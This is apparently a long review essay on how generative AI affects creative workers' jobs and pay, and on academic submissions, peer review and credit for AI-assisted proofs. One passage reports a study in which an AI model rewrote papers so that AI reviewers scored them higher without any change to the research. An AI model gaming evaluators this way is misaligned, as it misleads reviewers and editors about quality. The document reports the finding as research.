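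These gains went mostly to programmers, and translators can't easily switch to programming. Creative workers can gain by using the tools in their own field, and Goldberg and Lam cite a study that found artists who adopted image generators produced more and better work. On Pixiv, though, hardly any established artists switched to them. The Upwork and job-post studies can't show how much more a freelancer earns by finishing a job faster, because clients may respond by offering less for the job.

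Prices are harder to study than jobs, because a falling average can mean that clients pay less for the same work or that they now hire people only for small corrections. The clearest price change so far, the fall for AI art projects that Yang and Zhang cite, followed a court ruling rather than an improvement in the technology. In the wider labour market for artists, Makridis (2026) finds that the adjustment so far looks like a reorganisation of the work. Artists produce more drafts and versions, and their hours may rise before their pay changes.

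### Stack Overflow

Programmers on Stack Overflow answer each other's questions without pay and earn reputation points for their answers. ChatGPT can answer many of the same questions immediately.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Some Russian and Chinese programmers did get access, so the true effect was probably larger. The estimate also reflects the models of early 2023. Current models are far better at both programming and mathematics, so the mathematics forums would no longer be a fair comparison.

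Many people stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow, which left the volunteers with fewer to answer. On Unsplash, by contrast, the photographers stopped contributing photos. As Dai and colleagues put it, Stack Overflow users consumed AI answers instead of helping to produce new ones. Paying the volunteers would not bring back the questions. The loss still affects other people, because an answer on Stack Overflow helps everyone who later searches for it, while an answer from ChatGPT stays in one person's chat. It also removes a source of new training data.

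Researchers disagree about who left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar falls among experienced and inexperienced users, but *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that the fall was concentrated among newer users. Peukert and colleagues note that findings also differ on what happened to the quality of answers. Burtch and colleagues found no fall in programmers' discussions on Reddit over the same period, probably because people go there partly for company, which chatbots replace less well than answers.

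### Why machine output replaces some work sooner

The markets differ in how well AI performs and in what buyers want. Someone who needs a picture of a petrol pump or an answer to a coding error doesn't care who made it, so an AI version only has to be good enough. Many of the short-term writing jobs that clients used to post on freelancing sites are similar. But a listener who follows a particular singer wants that singer's next song, and a cheaper, anonymous song is not a close substitute. This difference is also why background music for shops and videos is probably more exposed than Deezer's overall figures suggest.

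Work that has to fit with other work is harder for AI to replace. Comics were safer than single illustrations in 2022 because their panels have to match, and longer freelance jobs held up better than short ones. This protection lasts only until the models improve, which may already have happened for comics.

Platforms and laws also affect the outcome. The stock-image marketplace let AI pictures compete on equal terms and lost a third of its sales of human-made pictures, except under brand names, where it banned AI pictures. Deezer leaves AI songs out of its recommendations, and hardly anybody hears them. Amazon neither labels nor hides AI novels, and by 2025 new novels without AI text were earning less than in 2023. These products and their customers differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that the rules caused the different results. Still, the low share of AI listening on Deezer is poor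 evidence of what would happen on a service without such rules.

The form of the loss depends on how creators are paid. When prices are fixed, as with stock images, they make fewer sales. Freelancers can keep a client by charging less, so a count of jobs understates what they lose. Where nobody is paid, the only visible change is in how much people share, which also depends on whether they trust the site that hosts their work.

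## What creators report and what pay records show

A website's data cover only activity on that site. An illustrator who sells fewer stock images may make up the money through an agent, and most commissions leave no public record. To learn about creators' whole incomes, researchers have to ask them or use payroll and household statistics. In recent British surveys, roughly 40% to 60% of creators report losing work or income to AI, but American statistics up to 2024 show no clear fall in artists' earnings.

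### Illustrators and photographers

The Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that 46% had lost work because a client used generative AI instead, and that clients had hired 36% to copy an AI-generated picture. Comic artists reported both experiences. Illustrators who copy an AI picture still get paid, but they don't invent the image, which is probably the part of the job that many of them enjoy most.

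*AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, reports more of the results. More than half of the illustrators said their illustration income had fallen in the past 12 months, and 22% said it had fallen by more than half. Some 31% had faced pressure to accept lower fees. Among those who knew they had lost jobs to AI and could estimate the cost, over half put it at £2,500 or more for the year, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. In the Glasgow survey, £2,500 is a fifth of what the median UK visual artist earned.

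The share of illustrators who had lost work to AI rose from 32% in 2025 to 46% in 2026. Part of this rise is almost automatic because the figure includes any past loss, so an illustrator who lost a job in 2024 still counts in 2026. The rise means that about a fifth of the illustrators who had not yet lost a job to AI did so that year. If another fifth of the remainder did so the next year, the share would reach 57%, even though the rate of first losses had not changed.

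The result also depends on who answered. Among illustrators who identified as part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. The overall figure of 46% implies that about 42% of respondents were in the first group. If only 20% had been, the same rates within each group would have given an overall figure of 41%.

Photographers report more lost work and higher incomes. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), about 600 of the estimated 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers answered its survey. While 58% had lost work to AI, respondents' income had risen by 10% in a year. Both can be true. For example, a photographer who goes from 20 jobs at £1,000 each to 16 at £1,375 has lost four jobs but earns 10% more. So the share of people who have lost any work is a poor measure of how much poorer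 they are.

The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) describes a similar split among 1,500 illustrators worldwide. Median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but fell for part-timers.

### Authors

Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published British novelists in 2025, along with 74 people such as editors and literary agents. The university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 39% of the novelists said they had already lost income to generative AI, 85% expected to lose some in future, and 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely.

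Some of the lost income came from other work that supports novelists while they write. A novelist who pays the rent with copywriting can lose that income to AI while selling as many books as before. The Kindle data described earlier would not show this loss, but losing that income could still stop the novelist from finishing the next book.

A third of the novelists used AI themselves, mainly for tasks such as looking up information. An older survey of 787 members of the Society of Authors, a British trade union, suggests that use varies by job. The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* reports that 37% of translators and 25% of non-fiction writers in that survey had used AI to support their work. Translators were the most likely to use AI and also reported the most lost work, which makes sense, because their clients can also use software to do much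 of a translation. Neither survey shows whether writers who use AI earn more than those who don't.

Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026) is more positive, finding that demand for dedicated creative roles rose. It combines a survey of 1,433 American and British creatives with American job advertisements. Adobe sells AI image tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though it may well be right about advertised jobs. Companies rarely advertise a £300 book illustration as a job, so the finding is weak evidence about freelancers.

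The largest figure in these surveys comes from the International Federation of Reproduction Rights Organisations (IFRRO), whose members license copying on behalf of authors and publishers. *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues* (Albanese, 2026) reports that more than 90% of nearly 2,000 respondents agreed that generative AI had "directly and negatively impacted" rightsholders' earnings. *When AI builds on others' works* (Stockholm University, 2026), published by the employer of the law professor who worked on the study, describes the same result as being about respondents' own earnings. The difference matters because someone whose income hasn't changed can still agree that AI has hurt authors in general, which probably explains much of the gap between IFRRO's 90% and the novelists' 39%. Stockholm University also says that the survey found "measurable revenue losses", but the share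 of respondents who agree that there was a loss doesn't measure its size.

### Who answers, and what they can know

The bodies that run these surveys also campaign on AI, and they told people so when recruiting them. The Association of Illustrators' survey invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, mentions reduced fees and imitation of illustrators' styles before the first question. The association says it will use the answers for campaigning and talks with government, and asks readers to share the link. It also invites people whom AI has not affected to respond, but they have less reason to complete the ten-minute survey. IFRRO recruited faster. Copyright Agency's *Call for responses to short survey on market impact of generative AI* (2026) went out to the Australian licensing body's members on 3 July with a deadline of 8 July.

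Suppose that creators who have lost work are *k* times as likely to answer as those who haven't. If a share *s* of the respondents report a loss, the true share is

*s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

| Group and reported loss | Share of respondents | True share if *k* = 2 | True share if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators who lost work, 2025 | 32% | 19% | 14% |
| Illustrators who lost work, 2026 | 46% | 30% | 22% |
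| Photographers who lost work, 2026 | 58% | 41% | 32% |
| Novelists who lost income, 2025 | 39% | 24% | 18% |

We can't get a precise share from the surveys because nobody knows *k*. Among photographers, the true figure could be anywhere between 12% and 92%, because 2,400 members didn't answer. But even if *k* were 3, more than a fifth of illustrators would have lost work to AI. Selective answering is unlikely to explain the whole rise among illustrators, since *k* would have had to grow 1.8-fold in a year.

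Selection can work the other way too. An illustrator who gave up last year has probably left the association and won't see the invitation.

Question wording also affects survey results. Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports on a University of Exeter survey in which 78% of British creatives agreed that AI-generated work often feels homogenised and is less likely to connect with audiences. That statement combines two claims, so someone who accepts the first but doubts the second cannot answer accurately.

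Honest respondents may also be wrong about why they lost work. Clients who stop getting in touch seldom explain why. Illustrators interviewed for Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* also blamed budget cuts, agencies that had lost contracts and publications that had closed. According to 新京报, the Association of Illustrators warns against blaming AI alone, because a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets have hurt illustrators too. Respondents can also underestimate AI's effect, because they don't notice the commissions that new clients would have offered before image generators existed. Creators often don't know whether anyone has used their work to train AI, either. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that 77% of 13,574 British authors did not know.

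### Pay before and after ChatGPT

Pay statistics avoid these problems because nobody collects them to study AI. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025), published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, uses two American sources from 2017 to 2024. A government survey of employers covers people on a payroll, while the Census Bureau's American Community Survey covers households and so includes the self-employed.

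Makridis uses a version of difference-in-differences that scores each artistic occupation by the share of its tasks that a language model could do or help with, instead of dividing occupations into affected and unaffected groups. The scores Makridis lists in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* include about 0.70 for composers and music directors, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers.

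The next step is to compare pay across the exposure scores, year by year. Dancers' and composers' scores differ by 0.66. If average pay rose by 10% for dancers and 6.7% for composers between 2022 and 2024, the shortfall of 3.3 points would equal 5 points per unit of exposure. The actual estimates use all the artistic occupations together. Because only changes in pay count, permanent differences, such as composers always earning more than dancers, cancel out. So does inflation, as long as it affects everyone equally. If AI reduced pay, the more exposed occupations should fall behind after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and not before.

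In both sources, the estimated effect of AI exposure on earnings was close to zero and sometimes slightly positive. In the household data, earnings in more exposed occupations rose a little in 2023, and the gain faded somewhat in 2024. The effect on employment is less clear, since in some versions of the analysis employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations in 2023.

The clearest change was that people in more exposed occupations began working longer hours in 2022 and were still doing so in 2024. Stable yearly earnings can therefore mean lower hourly pay. If hours rise by 5% and earnings stay the same, hourly pay falls by nearly 5%. Makridis, writing for the Association for Cultural Economics International, suggests that the extra drafts and versions mentioned earlier may explain the longer hours. But ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of 2022, so something else probably started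 the increase.

The pandemic also weakens the comparison. Theatres closed in 2020, and live performers, who have the lowest exposure scores, had the most lost work to recover afterwards. Their recovery would make the exposed occupations look worse, which could explain the slower employment growth in 2023 but not why earnings held up.

A more serious problem is that the scores measure exposure to language models, whereas illustrators compete mainly with image generators. If image generators hurt occupations with middling scores, the comparison could miss it. A high score also doesn't mean that AI replaces the worker, because the scores include tasks that AI only helps with.

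### How both can be right

Most of the gap between the surveys and the statistics could disappear if researchers measured the same people in the same year. The illustrators' survey covers Britain in 2026, while the pay data cover America up to 2024, before image generators improved greatly. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), Makridis also warns that the study covers an early period and that its estimates are uncertain.

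Averages can also hide losses that are large for a few people. Suppose 40% of illustrators lose 10% of their income, so that illustrators' average income falls by 4%. American statistics count illustrators in the same occupation as painters and sculptors. If illustrators were a fifth of that group, its average income would fall by 0.8%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary yearly changes.

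Payroll data leave out freelancers. When a magazine stops commissioning drawings and has a salaried designer generate them, its payroll doesn't change. Household surveys include freelancers but generally classify people by their main job, so someone who gives up illustration drops out of the average for illustrators. If 80 of 100 illustrators earn £25,000 and the other 20 earn £5,000, their average is £21,000. If the 20 leave and the rest lose a tenth of their income, the average rises to £22,500, although illustrators' total income has fallen by 14%.

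The pay data so far are good evidence that artists' earnings did not collapse generally before 2025, but weak evidence about freelance illustrators since then. The surveys are convincing evidence that many illustrators have lost some work, but are much less informative about how much income AI has taken. A study that followed individual creators' tax records, including those of people who left creative work, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

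### Motivation, training and leaving the profession

Some illustrators have already moved to other work. In interviews with Creative Boom, Tim Easley said he took a full-time design job because so little freelance work was coming in, and Tom Parsons said he got a teaching licence and started teaching art. Easley's move would appear in payroll data as a job gained. Parsons said, "I lost the motivation for being ghosted by potential clients", which sounds more like losing interest in chasing clients than in drawing. Rachael Presky moved towards fine art and enjoyed it. In the effort formula, pay *r* fell for these illustrators, while satisfaction *m* remained and drew them to other kinds of art.

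The wider surveys partly support this reading. The Daily Cartoonist reports that illustrators' enjoyment of their work stayed steady in 2025, even as more of them struggled with their mental health. Chatfield (2026) reports that 69% of 882 creative professionals had experienced burnout in the past year, and 77% of those in mid-career. AI may not be the cause. In Makridis's data from a Gallup panel of American workers, people who often use AI report more burnout, along with more job satisfaction. But most of the link disappears when Makridis follows the same people over time, so it seems that people in demanding jobs use AI more.

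Beginners may have more to lose than established artists. In *Is AI Killing Illustration?*, the illustrator Cedric Hohnstadt worries that AI is taking the small jobs on which beginners used to learn. But in one year, four clients who had tried AI and disliked the result came to Hohnstadt for a better version. AI can therefore bring work to experienced professionals while taking it from beginners. If fewer beginners learn the trade, it would take years for a shortage of experienced illustrators to appear. Adobe's study includes 3,300 people in eleven countries who are training for creative work, and a follow-up in a few years could show how many of them found it.

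No published study appears to have asked creators whether they plan to quit or produce less and then checked what the same people did. The closest evidence covers only what creators did. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin studied DeviantArt, an art-sharing site that introduced an image generator in November 2022 and added its users' pictures to the training data by default. Digital artists then published 21% fewer works, compared with artists who make physical crafts. On Unsplash, photographers in the training set also shared much less, but they were hardly more likely to leave. If other creators behave similarly, surveys that ask only about quitting will miss most of the response.

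The Association of Photographers reports something similar. Its members now show 46% fewer photographs on their public websites, and the association thinks this is most likely because they fear AI companies will copy their work. Asking the photographers who removed pictures would test that explanation. The other surveys offer little basis for follow-up research. IFRRO, for example, promised not to keep the email addresses it collected from respondents, so it can't ask them what they did next.

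## Research papers and peer review since 2022

Academics write articles for credit rather than royalties, and they get that credit only if colleagues read and trust their papers. Generative AI has made papers much quicker to write, but reviewers, who are usually unpaid, still have to judge them.

### More papers per author

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online, usually before a journal has reviewed them. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from three archives: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

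To find the AI-assisted papers, Kusumegi and colleagues had an OpenAI model rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They compared how often each word appeared in the originals and in the rewrites, then checked which set a later abstract resembled. They counted an author as an AI user from the first abstract that passed a threshold.

After researchers first showed signs of using AI, they posted more papers than similar researchers who showed none. The increase was 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, so someone who would otherwise have posted five papers on SSRN posted about eight. Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core AI subfields, where research was growing rapidly anyway.

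The researchers don't claim that AI caused the whole gain in output. Their method can detect AI use only when an author posts a paper, so it is more likely to flag people during a busy spell. If it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written abstracts, an author who posted two papers would have about a 10% chance of being mislabelled an AI user, and an author who posted ten would have about a 40% chance. A scientist who has just won a large grant might therefore post more papers and be labelled an AI user for the same reason. Comparing authors with their own past doesn't fix this, because the busy spell is new.

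The data also end in June 2024, 19 months after ChatGPT's release. Current models can do far more of the work on a paper, so the gains today may be quite different.

AI users also spread credit a little more widely. They were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months newer and had slightly fewer citations. At least up to 2024, AI tools don't seem to have kept steering researchers to the same famous papers, as some people had feared they would.

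### Complex prose as a signal

Kusumegi and colleagues then asked whether good writing still tells a reader anything about the research. They measured complexity with the Flesch reading-ease score, which is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, an abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 34. One with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 12 and is much harder to read. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign of the score, so higher numbers mean more complex prose.

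Among papers written without AI, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to have appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern in all three archives, and also when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

Publication is a rough measure of quality, especially for a paper only a few months old. So they also looked at all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for rejected papers. The scores showed the same reversal.

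The reversal is a problem mainly for people who have to judge papers quickly. Suppose that 50% of plain papers are good, whether or not they are AI-assisted, while 60% of complex human-written papers and 40% of complex AI-assisted papers are good. If half of all papers are AI-assisted and an editor can't tell which, complex and plain papers are each good 50% of the time, so the editor learns nothing about quality from the complexity of the prose. Economists' signalling models predict this sort of loss once everyone can easily produce polished prose.

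However, reviewers who read the papers properly were not fooled, since the reversal came from their own scores and decisions. Another possible explanation is that AI tends to write complex prose, so among AI-assisted papers the complexity score may partly measure how much of the text the software wrote. Authors who leave most of the writing to software may also have put less work into the research.

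### What editors saw at one journal

Preprint archives accept almost everything, so they can't show how editors respond. In April 2026, the editors of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, published evidence on this from their own journal. Their study, *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), covers 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews since January 2021. They scored the abstracts with Pangram, the AI detector that the ebook studies used.

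Submissions to the journal were 42% higher in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022. This isn't quite a before-and-after comparison, because ChatGPT was already available for about half of the earlier period. The rise was twice the one the journal saw during the pandemic. Submissions with little or no AI text fell, so papers with more AI text account for all of the growth. By February 2026, most submissions contained some AI text.

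The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected by editors without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI did not hurt a paper's chances, and the small advantage in the second row could easily be chance. Papers above 30% did much worse. The 3.2% in the last row will probably rise a little, because 46 of the 144 heavily AI-written papers that reached reviewers had received neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise when the editors counted.

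When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer predicted the editors' decision. This suggests that authors who submit weaker papers use AI more, as less successful novelists do, rather than that AI makes papers worse. The comparison is a weak test, though, because few authors submit to one journal often enough to be compared with themselves. The cause makes little difference to the editors, who receive the weak papers either way.

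Gartenberg and colleagues also report that writing quality fell sharply, mainly because the average abstract's Flesch readability score dropped by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Kusumegi and colleagues used the same score but treated hard prose as a traditional sign of merit, whereas Gartenberg and colleagues treat it as bad writing. At *Organization Science*, easier abstracts had a slightly lower risk of rejection, so complex prose probably never impressed these editors much. Both teams agree that AI makes academic prose harder to read.

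AI text also appears in more than 30% of recent reviews. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data. They measured this by counting words such as "framework" and "sample", a method that is crude but hard to bias. AI reviews didn't noticeably change which papers the journal rejected, perhaps because editors ignored them.

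Very little AI text has reached print in the journal, but keeping it out has taken a lot of work. The journal went from six to eleven deputy editors, who do the first screening, and roughly doubled its active senior editors to 60. Some deputy editors now handle over 250 papers a year.

### Researchers who write in a second language

The best argument for AI writing tools is that they help researchers who have good results but poor English. Most prestigious journals publish in English, which has always given native speakers an advantage unrelated to the quality of their science.

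The preprint data support this argument. Kusumegi and colleagues guessed authors' backgrounds from names and institutions. Output rose most for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, by 43.0% on arXiv and about 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN. For authors with European names in English-speaking countries, gains ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN.

At *Organization Science*, editors rejected papers without review about 32 percentage points more often when every author worked in a country where English isn't the main language. Using AI didn't narrow the gap. Heavy AI use was associated with a 19-point higher rejection rate for these teams and others alike.

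The two findings are compatible, because a researcher who writes 89% more papers can publish at least as many as before even if their acceptance rate falls by up to 47%. If AI doesn't change the decision on a given paper, as the same-author comparison suggests, it still saves weeks of work for a researcher who writes slowly in English.

This gain also falls short of the promised level playing field. If bad English had caused most of the 32-point gap, fluent AI text should have closed some of it. The cause may instead be topics, methods or theoretical framing, which a writing tool won't fix. Kusumegi and colleagues also worry that editors who can no longer judge by prose may judge by the author's reputation and university, which would hurt many of the same people.

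### Time saved and ideas waiting

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists about how AI had affected their work. Nearly half used it every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. AI probably speeds up the early stages most because that is where scientists use it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT.

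A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad, because a lab may still be testing more ideas than before. A lab that used to have ten ideas a month and test them all might now have fifteen and test twelve. Its backlog would grow by three a month, but it would run 20% more experiments. In an interview for Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu said the team hadn't looked at the quality of the extra ideas. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged them towards safer projects.

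Scientists spend some of the time they save checking the AI's output. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it this way. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking saves a little over five.

These are people's own estimates, and people are not very good at estimating time saved. Most of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may include too many keen AI users. The direction of the result is still believable, because journals also report that producing ideas and drafts has become faster than testing or judging them.

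### Who pays for an extra paper

An author who is deciding whether to write another paper compares the likely benefit with the cost. If an accepted paper is worth *b* to the author, the chance of acceptance is *q* and the writing costs *c*, the paper is worth submitting when

*q* × *b* > *c*.

Suppose acceptance is worth 60 days of work to an author, because it counts towards promotion, and a weak paper has a 5% chance of being accepted. The expected benefit of submitting it is three days. If the paper takes 20 days to write, the author won't write it. If AI cuts the work to two days, the author gains a day on average by submitting it. But if three reviewers each spend a day on the paper, research as a whole loses two days, even though everyone has acted reasonably.

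By making papers easier to write, AI therefore does the most damage where promotion committees count them. Gartenberg and colleagues tested this with a list of 24 business journals that the University of Texas at Dallas has used to rank schools since 2005. Some schools published much more in those journals once the list existed, which suggests that they reward publishing there. After ChatGPT's release, these schools' submissions to *Organization Science* rose by about 1.2 a year more than those of schools with similar earlier records, and essentially all of the difference came from papers with AI text. Leaving out mainland China and Hong Kong reduces the figure to about 0.8. The measure of incentives is indirect, as the editors admit, but it predates ChatGPT, so AI can't have influenced it.

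Other publishers are also getting many more papers. According to figures collected in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), Elsevier's submissions rose by about 20% in 2025 and Springer Nature's by more than 30%, whereas scientific publishing grew by 4–6% a year for much of the twentieth century.

Reviewers were scarce before generative AI. On one large submission system, they accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the number accepted didn't fall. The shortage seems to come from journals asking for more reviews.

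Achim's model adds a reason to fear that reviewers will do less. In the model, reviewers volunteer because they expect their time to help good science. When papers become easier to produce, weak researchers can imitate strong ones, so reviewers spend more time on weak papers, find the work less worthwhile and stop agreeing to do it. This would not happen if editors could see quality directly. The loss of quality signals and the shortage of reviewers therefore make each other worse.

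### Limiting submissions

The most direct remedy is to cap how many papers an author may submit, as the theoretical computer science conference STOC has done for 2027. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* lists fees and annual caps among its options.

The main objection is that a cap stops only authors who submit in bulk. The 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science* came from 11,887 authors. With three authors per paper, which is a guess, each author would average fewer than two submissions in five years, so a cap of two a year would hardly affect them. Caps make more sense at conferences where large groups submit many papers, but there they also restrict productive people whose papers are good, and rejected authors can still submit elsewhere.

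Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, examine a voluntary lottery that rejects some papers at random before review, which would leave reviewers more time for the rest. In their model, researchers with weak papers join if they care enough about the quality of what everyone else reads.

The lottery's gains depend heavily on how much reviewing improves when the load falls. Tang and colleagues assume that removing a share *L* of all papers by lottery multiplies the error in reviewers' scores by (1 − *L*)^*β*, and they mostly set *β* to 8. Removing 10% of papers then cuts the error by 57%, which seems implausibly large. With *β* = 1, the cut is 10%. They also cite evidence that load may have little effect on reviewing. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, two independent panels disagreed about roughly a quarter of papers, and a repeat with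 five times as many submissions found the same rate.

### Charging authors and paying reviewers

A fee makes authors bear some of the burden they place on peer review. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest a fee that rises with the number of papers an author has under review, so that most authors would pay little.

Existing submission fees are too low to deter many people. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, reports that only 118 of the 600 highest-ranked economics journals charge for submission, with a median fee of $125. On a central estimate, an acceptance is worth about $12,500 to the author, so a $125 fee deters only papers with less than a 1% chance of acceptance. Deterring papers with less than a 5% chance would take a $625 fee, which a rich university could easily pay but a researcher in a poor country often couldn't. Discounts for poorer authors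 would help, but they would also weaken the deterrent where the pressure to publish is strong and money is short.

Journals could use the fees to pay reviewers. Fourie doubts that this would produce many more reviews, since academics review for reasons that money doesn't easily change, but Achim cites experiments in which reviewers did respond to payment. A bigger difficulty is that reviewers can now generate a report with AI in minutes. If journals pay per report, they give reviewers the same incentive that universities gave authors, unless an editor checks each report before paying.

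### Letting AI review

Some conferences have tried AI-assisted review, with decent results. In 2025, ICLR gave reviewers AI feedback on their draft reviews, and 27% of those who received it revised them. AAAI, another large AI conference, supplied AI-written reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting. Survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but they also thought these reviews overemphasized minor points and contained technical errors.

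Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI should not write reviews yet. They report that reviewers are already using it, and that an AI detector classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. In their test on 60 of the papers, AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did, so a second AI review gave the editor less new information than a second human review would.

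Baumann and colleagues object to AI reviewers mainly because authors can game them. The researchers gave an AI model papers and an AI review of each, and asked it to rewrite the papers without human help. The rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on average with AI reviewers, although the research was the same. Any author could do this without breaking a conference rule.

Human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did. An accepted paper had a higher human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher AI score 71% of the time. This comparison favours the human reviewers because there were more human reviews than AI reviews, and the human reviews strongly influenced the decisions.

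Fourie's model shows what gaming could do to a journal that uses AI only for papers its reviewers can't reach. The journal receives 400 submissions, of which 160 are good, and its expert reviewers have time to judge a random 100, which they do perfectly. If the journal rejects the rest unread, it accepts 40 good papers and rejects 120 equally good ones. If an AI instead screens the other 300, passing three-quarters of the good papers and a fifth of the weak ones, the journal accepts 130 good papers and 36 weak ones in total, which many editors would consider a fair trade.

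But authors can run the same software before they submit. If fixing the problems it flags takes little work, all 300 papers pass, and the journal accepts 160 good papers and 180 weak ones. An AI screen is therefore most useful for catching errors that authors can fix only by improving the research, such as a wrong calculation, and least useful for judging whether a paper sounds convincing.

Banning AI from peer review is not easy. For its 2026 meeting, the machine-learning conference ICML had some reviewers agree not to use AI, and hid markers in the papers to detect those who used it anyway. It found violations in about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result.

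### Counting fewer papers

Limits, fees and screening don't remove an author's reason for submitting. In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*, Lamar Pierce, the editor-in-chief of *Organization Science*, says universities should stop counting publications and judge scholars on their best few contributions. A tenth mediocre paper would then have a *b* close to zero in the inequality above, so an author would gain almost nothing by submitting it, however little work it took to write.

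Universities have reasons for counting papers, though. Judging quality takes much longer and is partly subjective, and Pierce notes that many public universities use counts to guard against biased evaluation. A promotion case also passes from the department to a university committee and then to senior managers, and each group knows less about the field than the one before. A chemist on the committee can see which of two management researchers has published more papers, but may have no idea whose papers are better.

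## Who gets credit when AI finds the result

Even a committee that ignores paper counts and reads only a candidate's few best papers has to assume that the candidate did most of the thinking. That assumption became unsafe in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026, when AI systems began to settle famous open problems. These fields are a good test case because computers can check proofs, so people can argue about who deserves credit without also arguing about whether the result is right.

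### The Riemann hypothesis and the Clay prize

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model, Claude. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that, the next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed the steps.

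Alpöge says he chose the approach. He had two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that amazed him, including one that fixed the length of a chain of constructions on which the argument depends. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his summary: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

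Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so his praise helps his employer. But the praise also reduces his own share of the credit, which makes it easier to believe.

In an earlier case, described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model. Claude did not prove it, but in August 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had shown that more than 66% of the points the hypothesis concerns lie where it predicts, up from about 42% previously. Few people would credit that employee with the mathematics. Alpöge clearly contributed more, but nobody knows whether the model would have found the full proof without him. Anthropic could learn something about this by giving the same model the problem without his ideas.

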